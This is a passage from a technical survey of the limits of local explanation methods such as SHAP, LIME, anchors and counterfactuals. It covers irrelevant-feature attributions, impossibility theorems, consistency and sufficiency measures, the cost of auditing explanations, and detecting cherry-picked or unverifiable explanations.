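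With all 16 inputs equally weighted, the base value is 0.1875. Being unmuted contributes 0.172 and each quiet sensor contributes −0.120, which brings the total to 0. Being unmuted has the largest contribution, even though it is irrelevant, because unmuted alarms sound more often on average than muted ones. That is true but doesn't help explain the silence.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every function of four yes-or-no features except the two constant ones. The middle column of the table gives the share of functions with the problem for at least one input. The last column gives the share of all function-input pairs affected, which we calculated from their counts.

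| Problem | Functions affected | Inputs affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero contribution | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a contribution of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest contribution | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The 61.7% figure overstates how often a single explanation gives a wrong ranking, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that wrong rankings also occur in functions with any number of yes-or-no features, so they aren't limited to tiny models.

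Most of these functions don't resemble anything a person would build or train. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) therefore examines two published decision trees, one for a medical diagnosis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 20% of inputs to the medical tree (151 of 768) and 17% of inputs to the fruit tree (82 of 486). The same happened for between 11.5% and 33.3% of tested inputs to decision diagrams built from five public datasets. These rates are higher than the 10% for arbitrary functions, but the tests of the trees counted every possible combination of feature values equally, so the rate among real patients could be higher or lower.

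### Do the two sides mean the same thing by relevance?

Defenders of SHAP can reply that none of this violates its properties. SHAP guarantees a zero contribution only to a feature that never changes v, whichever other features are present. Debt changes the score of applicants without a guarantor, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. An abductive explanation identifies which of this applicant's values fix the output, while a SHAP contribution also reflects what would happen if some of those values were unknown.

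SHAP contributions and abductive explanations can differ for good reason, as they do in the medical tree. For one patient with an output of 1, age and area of residence were enough to fix the prediction, and so were age and the absence of vomiting. The absence of petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin, was irrelevant but had a contribution of −0.143, while residence and vomiting had only 0.045 each. For other inputs to the same tree, the presence of petechiae alone was enough for an output of 1. Their absence is therefore evidence against this patient's prediction, and the negative SHAP contribution reflects that. An abductive explanation omits it because evidence against a prediction can't help guarantee it.

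Marques-Silva and Huang answer that advocates have promised more. They quote a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko introduced an earlier form of these explanations and claimed that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. If "the prediction" means the output for this applicant, the guarantor example contradicts the claim. If it means the model's outputs in general, the claim is correct, but it doesn't support using the contributions to rank the reasons for one output.

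They conclude that using Shapley values for explanation is "fundamentally flawed", which goes further than their examples support. The contributions correctly divide the difference between the prediction and the average, and a doctor may want to know about evidence against a diagnosis. But the objection does apply to a common use of SHAP, in which someone reads the top few features as the reasons for a decision and ignores the rest. That person can't tell from the contributions alone whether a highly ranked feature was needed for the output.

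### Changing what the contributions add up to

Another reply keeps Shapley values but changes the value function v. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problems solely to the choice of v. It proposes a v that depends only on whether the features present are sufficient for the prediction, a design borrowed from the study of voting power. We can write this as v(S) = 1 if the features in S fix the prediction and v(S) = 0 if they don't.

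For the applicant with a guarantor, v is 1 when the guarantor is present and 0 otherwise, so the guarantor contributes 1 in both orderings and debt contributes 0. In the alarm example, v is 1 only when all three quiet sensors are present, so each sensor contributes ⅓ and the mute switch contributes 0.

This always gives irrelevant features a contribution of zero. If adding a feature makes an insufficient set sufficient, the new set must contain an abductive explanation that includes that feature. An irrelevant feature is in no abductive explanation, so all its marginal effects are zero. A relevant feature makes at least one insufficient set sufficient, so its contribution is always positive.

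The disadvantage is that the contributions now add up to 1 whatever the model's output is, so they no longer account for the applicant's score. They also can't be negative, so they can't show evidence against the patient's diagnosis. Calculating them requires deciding whether sets of features are sufficient, which is hard to prove for large networks.

The result also depends on what counts as the same prediction. Suppose the lender approves scores of 1 or more, and we explain the approval instead of the score. Low debt is then sufficient too, since any applicant with low debt scores 1 or 2. Each feature contributes ½, although debt was irrelevant to the exact score. For models with numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues count two outputs as the same if they are within a chosen tolerance of each other. Changing that tolerance can also make an irrelevant feature relevant.

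### How local are LIME and SHAP?

Readers may also expect a local explanation to describe how the model behaves near x. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, tested this expectation with a function that has two regimes:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}2x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1>0\\ -x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1\le 0\end{cases}$$

With the second feature fixed at 2, the output is 8 when the first feature is positive and −4 otherwise. If the first feature is 0.01, a tiny decrease would reverse the sign of the output, whereas at 3 it would take a large one. One might therefore expect the first feature to matter more at 0.01.

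SHAP gives the same contributions at both points. If the background features are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, the base value is 0.5 and the contributions are:

| Value of first feature | Output | Contribution of first | Contribution of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything above 0 | 8 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0 or below | −4 | −3.75 | −0.75 |

The sum is correct in both rows, but the contributions don't show how close x is to the boundary. SHAP compares x with the whole background, half of which lies on the other side of the boundary, however far x is from it.

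LIME's results were also constant on each side, even though LIME gives more weight to altered inputs close to x. In the version for tabular data that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe, closeness depends on how many features keep their original values, and the replacement values come from the whole population. An altered input can therefore have the same weight whether a feature changed slightly or by a huge amount.

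Their alternative, Neighbourhood SHAP, gives more weight to background inputs closer to x. The contributions still add up exactly, but to the difference between f(x) and the average output for nearby inputs. Suppose an applicant scores 5, the average over all applicants is 3, and the average over similar applicants is 6. SHAP's contributions then total 2, while Neighbourhood SHAP's total −1. She scores above the overall average but below the average for similar applicants, and either comparison could be the useful one.

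In the two-regime example, Neighbourhood SHAP gives the first feature less credit as x moves away from the boundary. However, someone has to choose the neighbourhood's width. If it is very wide, the method becomes ordinary SHAP, and if it is very narrow, every contribution shrinks towards zero because the neighbours are nearly identical to x. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the contributions over a range of widths, which requires no further runs of the model.

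Fitting a straight line very close to x instead can also mislead. When the first feature was between −0.4 and 0, such a line gave the second feature a clearly positive attribution, even though raising that feature from 2 lowers the output in this range. This happened because the fit included outputs from across the boundary.

Comparing x with distant inputs also makes SHAP easier to manipulate. Many of the mixed inputs that SHAP uses to calculate v are unlike any real person. A developer can train a second model to recognise these artificial inputs and use it to build a system that discriminates by race on real people but not on the artificial inputs. SHAP's contributions can make this system look fair. They still add up to its real output for x, because x is a real input. In a test on data about reoffending, Neighbourhood SHAP was less affected by this attack because it relies more on realistic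 inputs.

### Credit for features the model doesn't use near x

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) studies models that use different features in different regions. For example, a lender might score applicants under 30 on income and debt, and older applicants on pension savings and property. Pension savings can't affect a 25-year-old's score, yet SHAP will usually give them a nonzero contribution.

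The credit comes from combinations in which her age is absent. SHAP then draws an age from the background, and for the older ages the model uses the pension formula. Amoukou and Brunel show that, with independent features, the contribution is proportional to the share of the background in the other region. It is also proportional to the feature's coefficient there and to how far its value in x is from average. If half the background is 30 or older and that formula gives 4 points per unit of pension savings, a 25-year-old with 2 units more than average gets

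½ × ½ × 4 × 2 = 2 points

The first ½ is the share of orderings in which pension savings come before age, and the second is the share of older applicants. Someone advising her might wrongly tell her that her pension savings had helped.

Amoukou and Brunel's general theorem covers models that follow a different linear formula in each of several box-shaped regions. In these models, a feature can get a nonzero contribution even if it has no effect in x's region and plays no part in setting the regions' borders. They call such a feature irrelevant both locally and globally, but it may still affect the output in another region, as pension savings do. If the model never uses a feature, and the features are independent, its Shapley contribution is zero. Amoukou and Brunel extend the argument to ReLU networks, which are also linear within regions. The borders between those regions are usually slanted,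 though, so the theorem for boxes doesn't directly cover these networks.

Amoukou and Brunel report that LIME has the same problem, and propose R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates). It measures how much worse each person's prediction becomes when a model is missing a particular feature. It then groups people for whom the same features matter, and gives each person their group's average importance for each feature. In the lending example, the 25-year-old would ideally join a group in which pension savings have little or no importance.

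Unlike SHAP's contributions, these importances measure how useful a feature is for predicting the real outcome, and calculating them involves training further models with each feature left out in turn. They don't add up to the original model's output, so R-LOCO trades local accuracy for a description of the group.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a rich enough class of models, no method of working out a model's local behaviour from the contributions is guaranteed to succeed. The theorem covers every explanation method with both completeness, which makes the contributions add up exactly, and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's contribution is the same as it would be if its function were the whole model.

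SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem is about the limits of what a user can infer from contributions that satisfy them. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but the two properties are compatible.

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the score depends only on income. The baseline applicant earns £20,000, and applicant x earns £50,000 and scores 5. Completeness then requires income's contribution to be 5 minus the baseline's score. The table compares three models that give the same scores for incomes near £50,000.

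| Score at £20,000 | Contribution of income | Effect of an extra £1,000 at £50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 9 | −4 | +0.1 |

We could also build three models with the same contributions in which an extra £1,000 lowers the score by 0.1. So we can't tell from a contribution of 4 whether a higher income would help. The same problem arises in models with many features. When a model adds up a separate function of each feature, linearity makes each feature's contribution depend only on its own function.

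The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the interval around x that the user wants to know about, as £20,000 does here. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any local behaviour in question with different straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU neural networks meet this condition. As stated, the theorem covers continuous features, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof works for features with more than a few distinct values.

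They then consider a user who has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. The user's specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour, and the sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second, each taken for the least favourable model. For any rule that uses only the contributions,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

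If the rule is guaranteed to recognise falling scores at least 90% of the time, its guarantee for rising scores can be no higher than 10%. Guessing "falling" 90% of the time, without looking at the explanation, would do as well.

This is a worst-case result, so contributions may still be informative about some models people train. But for a simple family of one-feature models, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the contribution's sign differs from the sign of the local slope more than a quarter of the time on average.

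They also ran experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. For each, they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test inputs. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether increasing or decreasing it gave a higher output, and whether the feature had an unusually large effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. LIME and methods that use the gradient at x could do better on simple tables. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to random guessing.

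The poor result on the first question may be partly due to how the test used the contributions. It treated a larger contribution as evidence that increasing the feature would raise the output. This inference fails even for a linear model. If each extra year in a job raises the output, someone with fewer years than average still gets a negative contribution. Dividing that contribution by the difference between the person's years and the average would give the correct slope. The theorem still applies after any such adjustment, but the experiment doesn't show how much a better interpretation would have helped on real networks.

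Bilodeau and colleagues cite a real case of this misreading, a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that particular eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The guarantor's contribution was also zero, but removing the guarantor changed the applicant's score from 1 to 2.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows the model is simple enough, for example linear. Even when it does apply, the contributions can still add up to the difference between f(x) and the baseline, which is all that completeness guarantees.

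The gradient at x doesn't satisfy completeness, but where it exists, it correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. It isn't reliable for larger changes, which may cross into a region where the model behaves differently.

For those, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. To find out whether an extra £1,000 would help the applicant who earns £50,000, we can run the model at £51,000. To find out whether any raise of up to £10,000 would help, we need to try many incomes in that range, and more combinations if other features would change too.

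## Can a user check an explanation against other inputs?

An applicant usually can't run the lender's model, because many lenders keep their models confidential. But applicants could pool the decisions and explanations they have received and look for contradictions. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two ways to do this.

### Same explanation, same prediction?

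Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "savannah", with the explanation "contains a zebra". We could look at every other photograph that received this explanation and see whether the classifier also labelled it "savannah". Or we could check every photograph that contains a zebra, including those with a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree".

The share of matching predictions in the first group is the same-explanation consistency, which has nothing to do with SHAP's consistency axiom. The share in the larger group is the sufficiency. If e(x) is the explanation for x, and x′ is drawn from μ, the distribution of inputs that occur in practice, then

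$$\text{consistency}(x)=\Pr\big[f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;e(x')=e(x)\big]$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(x)=\Pr\big[f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\big]$$

Averaging either measure over all x gives a score for the whole method. An anchor applies to x′ if x′ satisfies its rule, so an anchor's sufficiency is its precision measured on real inputs instead of the altered inputs that the search samples.

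Dasgupta and colleagues give an example from the income data, in which their ensemble of boosted trees predicted that a 38-year-old farm worker earned no more than $50,000. They found one anchor for him with a precision threshold of 0.5 and another with a threshold of 0.95, and applied both to the test records.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Records that satisfy the rule | 7,438 | 1,690 |
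| Of these, records with the same prediction | 7,049 | 1,655 |
| Estimated sufficiency | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Records that received this rule as their explanation | 2,364 | 53 |
| Of these, records with the same prediction | 2,364 | 53 |
| Estimated same-explanation consistency | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The looser rule has perfect consistency despite its 389 exceptions, because all of them received a different anchor. We should expect this when there are only two possible predictions. No rule can be more than 50% precise for both, so the search shouldn't give the same rule to people with different predictions unless its sample is unrepresentative. Sufficiency is therefore a harder test for anchors than consistency.

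Both scores depend on μ. If people like the 389 exceptions became three times as common, the looser rule's sufficiency would fall from 0.95 to 0.86. Dasgupta and colleagues split the income data into two populations with different proportions of high earners and compared four explanation methods. Anchors had the highest consistency in one population (0.934), while SHAP with rounded contributions had the highest in the other (0.885). They therefore advise checking a method on the population that will receive its explanations. For example, an explanation of an animal classifier can reasonably ignore marsupials if the classifier is used in North America, but not if it is used in Australia.

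### Why SHAP passes and LIME does not

SHAP has perfect same-explanation consistency because of local accuracy. The output is the base value plus the contributions, so two inputs with the same base value and contributions must have the same output. This consistency requires the base value to be the same for every input or to be part of the explanation. In Neighbourhood SHAP, the base value varies between inputs, so contributions that total −1 could give a score of 5 for one applicant and 2 for another.

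LIME has no such guarantee. Dasgupta and colleagues tested it on a model that outputs 1 if two numbers have the same sign and 0 if they don't. The model gives 1 for (2.5, 0.5) and 0 for (−2.5, 0.5), but LIME gave the same explanation for both, with a weight of 0.44 on the second number and none on the first. It gave the first number no weight even though that number determined which class the model predicted. The explanations matched because LIME explained the predicted class each time, and a positive second number favoured that class in both cases.

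SHAP's perfect score is still a weak assurance, because it only concerns inputs with identical contributions, which are rare. The income data had 98 different SHAP explanations for every 100 people. A lender could get a perfect score by giving each applicant a unique serial number as the explanation, because no two applicants with different decisions would share one.

### When no explanation recurs

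In an experiment on film reviews, Dasgupta and colleagues included a method much like the serial numbers. The method, "All Words", explains a review's classification by quoting the whole review. Its consistency and sufficiency are both 1 by definition, but their estimate of each was 0.0.

To estimate either score from a sample of n inputs, they take each input in turn and find the others that match its explanation. For consistency, a match is an input that received the same explanation, and for sufficiency it is an input to which the explanation applies. If Nᵢ inputs match, counting the input itself, and Sᵢ of them have its prediction, the estimate is

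$$\widehat{M}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{S_i-1}{N_i-1}$$

An input with no other match in the sample counts as zero. None of the quoted reviews had another match, so every term was zero.

The experiment used a linear sentiment classifier and five samples of 1,000 reviews. "Top Coefficient" names the word with the largest coefficient in the classifier, and "First Word" always names the first word of the review.

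| Method | Consistency | Sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| First Word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All Words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The uniqueness column probably gives the number of different explanations divided by the number of reviews. The paper describes it as the fraction of reviews whose explanation was unique, but that can't be quite right. A review with a unique explanation adds zero to the consistency estimate, so Top Coefficient couldn't have scored above 0.50.

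The order of the methods is sensible, but the individual scores are hard to interpret. A low estimate can mean that other inputs contradicted the explanations or that there was nothing to compare them with. First Word probably has both problems. Many reviews begin with the same common words whatever their sentiment, while others begin with a word that starts no other review in the sample. It would help to report separately how many explanations had no match.

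Rounding the explanations makes more of them match. The table shows the estimated consistency of SHAP on six datasets when the contributions are exact, rounded to one decimal place, or reduced to the signs of the five largest.

| Dataset | Exact | One decimal place | Signs of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Bank marketing | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Forest cover | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
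| Heart disease | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Avila (manuscripts) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Chess | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.35 |

The true consistency of exact contributions is 1 in every row. Rounded contributions no longer add up to the output, so local accuracy doesn't guarantee their consistency and it has to be measured. The 0.95 for the income data is therefore evidence about the rounded explanations, which is relevant to users because few people read contributions to many decimal places.

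The sample must be large compared with the number of different explanations. If K explanations are equally common, an input has no match in the sample with probability of about

$$e^{-(n-1)/K}$$

This is 37% when n equals K and 5% when n is three times K. Dasgupta and colleagues tested the effect on decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true scores were 1. Very few samples gave an accurate estimate for a tree with 64 leaves, but it took 4,300 samples for the estimate to reach 0.9 for a tree with 2,048 leaves. That is close to the 0.88 that the formula gives if all leaves are equally common.

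### Explanations that no sample can verify

For some methods, even an enormous sample isn't enough to measure consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this with two methods of explaining the same model, on an infinite set of inputs where half the predictions are positive and half negative. One method gives every input its own explanation, so its consistency is 1. The other sorts the inputs into pairs with opposite predictions and gives both members of a pair the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5.

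An auditor could tell the methods apart by finding both members of a pair. But each input has only one partner among infinitely many inputs, so the probability that a finite sample includes a pair is zero. Under either method, all the explanations in the sample will differ from one another, and the auditor will see the same thing.

The proof assumes that the auditor knows nothing about how the method works. Someone who knows that All Words quotes the whole review can work out without a sample that its consistency is 1. The same is true of SHAP if the lender actually ran it, but an applicant who receives only a list of numbers has to take the lender's word that it did.

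### Testing a counterfactual as a region

A counterfactual has no conditions for other inputs to satisfy, but Dasgupta and colleagues show how to derive a region from it. If x′ is the closest input to x with a different prediction, every input closer to x than x′ must have the same prediction as x. The counterfactual's sufficiency is the share of those closer inputs that do have the same prediction as x.

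The lender would approve a refused applicant who had 1 more unit of savings or 2 more units of income. If it reports the income counterfactual, the region contains every combination of increases that adds up to less than 2. If we draw evenly from these combinations, we expect 25% to include at least 1 unit of savings and lead to approval. The sufficiency is therefore 0.75, and ten draws have a 94% chance of including at least one closer counterfactual.

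Smaller errors take more draws to find. If the lender reports "1.1 more units of savings" instead of 1, only about 0.8% of the closer combinations lead to approval, and a user needs about 360 draws for a 95% chance of finding one.

### How many decisions does an auditor need?

These draws require access to the model. An auditor who can only collect real decisions must wait for cases that happen to fall in the right region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases the auditor needs.

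A local explanation can be treated as a region around x together with a simple classifier that should match the model there. For an anchor, this classifier always outputs the model's prediction for x. The local loss is the share of real inputs in the region on which the classifier and the model disagree, so for an anchor it is 1 minus the sufficiency. An auditor receives a random sample of inputs with their predictions and explanations, and tries to estimate what share of explanations have a local loss above a chosen limit, γ.

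The difficulty depends on the locality, λ, which is the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an auditing procedure that needs a sample of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the permitted errors in the limit and in the estimated share. They also prove that no auditor can do much better in general. For almost any distribution of inputs, there is a model with anchor-like explanations for which an auditor with far fewer than 1/λ cases gets the wrong answer at least a third of the time. This is a worst case, but the reason for it applies widely, since one can't check a region without seeing inputs from it.

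Some anchors can be checked with a manageable number of cases. The average anchor for the neural network that predicted re-arrest covered about one test case in 90, so an auditor would need about 9,000 cases to find 100 that satisfied it. A single defendant wouldn't have that many, though a regulator might.

The regions can be far smaller when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine data spread over three nested spheres of nearly equal size, with a model that puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in another. When a point on the outer sphere is explained by a straight boundary within a ball around it, either the boundary is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is one input in nine for three features and about one in 1.2 billion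 for 20. They expect regions to be extremely small for images too, including the regions given by anchors, which consist mostly of unrealistic pictures.

These results don't cover SHAP because its contributions don't come with a region or a classifier to compare with the model. This doesn't make SHAP easier to audit, because an auditor would first have to decide what a set of contributions predicts for other inputs.

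*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying how many labelled examples one needs to predict the average label in each input's neighbourhood. For anchors, that average gives the precision. The task is impossible if infinitely many inputs lie outside one another's neighbourhoods and each has a neighbour with the opposite label. In that case, even knowing every prediction the model would make isn't enough, because the averages also depend on how common each input is. Solver proofs avoid this problem because they don't depend on a distribution.

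### If the auditor can choose the inputs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Even running it on inputs of their choice would help, because they could draw inputs directly from a small region instead of waiting for some to fall there. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) use this kind of access in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* to look for the largest cube around x in which an explanation stays accurate enough. Their program tests a cube by running the model on inputs inside it. If it finds no failure, it tries a larger cube. If it finds one, it tries a smaller cube.

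With evenly spread draws, the chance of overlooking a bad part of the cube is at most

$$e^{-Qp}$$

where Q is the number of runs and p is the share of the cube that the bad part fills. With p = 1%, 300 runs reduce this chance to 5%. With p at one in a million, it takes 3 million runs. One of their strategies saves runs by sampling more heavily around the worst points found so far. So choosing the inputs removes the cost of reaching a small region, but exceptions that are rare within the region are still expensive to find. And a cube can contain many inputs that no real person would have.

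A lender could also make testing unnecessary by disclosing certain facts about its model. In the savings and income example, the refused applicant's score is 0, the threshold is 1, and the score never changes by more than the total change in the two features. Anyone who knows this can work out that no total change smaller than 1 leads to approval, so the savings counterfactual must be the closest.

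Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that explanations need to be supported by knowledge about the model. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it, compared with knowing only the prediction. They measure complexity by how well the models in the set can fit random labels. By this standard, counterfactuals are uninformative if we know only that the model is a smooth function, but they become informative if we also know that its output can't change too quickly. SHAP and anchors are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but they become informative if we know the tree is shallow.

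Günther and colleagues conclude that one can't deduce "any tangible information" from current local explanations without such assurances. That applies to an auditor who wants to infer how the model treats other people, but it is too strong for an applicant who only wants to know one way to get approved, since a valid counterfactual gives her one. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could provide explanations that hold throughout a stated region, which an auditor could test.

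### Checking how the lender produced the explanation

None of these tests would catch a lender that chooses a convenient explanation from several true ones. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a lender tells a woman that she would have been approved with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. It doesn't mention that she would also have been approved if she had been a man. Both counterfactuals are valid, but the lender had said it preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by its own rule it should have given her the one about gender.

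An auditor who knows the rule might notice this, but the lender can pick a rule afterwards. Hinns and colleagues give five valid counterfactuals for another applicant. The one with the fewest changes alters her income and gender. If the lender measures distance on rescaled features instead, the closest one leaves her gender unchanged, at a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044. Their experiments suggest that even auditors with full access to the procedure would often miss cherry-picking. Ordinary variation between valid counterfactuals often affected their closeness, plausibility and number of changes more than cherry-picking did. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the procedure in advance instead of trying to detect manipulation later.

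*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) shows how a lender could prove that it followed a fixed procedure without revealing its model. The lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that lets the applicant verify that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model. The random numbers for LIME's samples combine a value from the lender with one from the applicant, so the lender can't keep redrawing the samples until it gets an explanation it likes.

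For neural networks and standard LIME, generating a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. Checking a proof is practical for a single applicant, who could not collect thousands of other people's decisions. But the proof only shows that the lender ran LIME as promised. LIME's linear approximation can still differ from the model's output, even at x.
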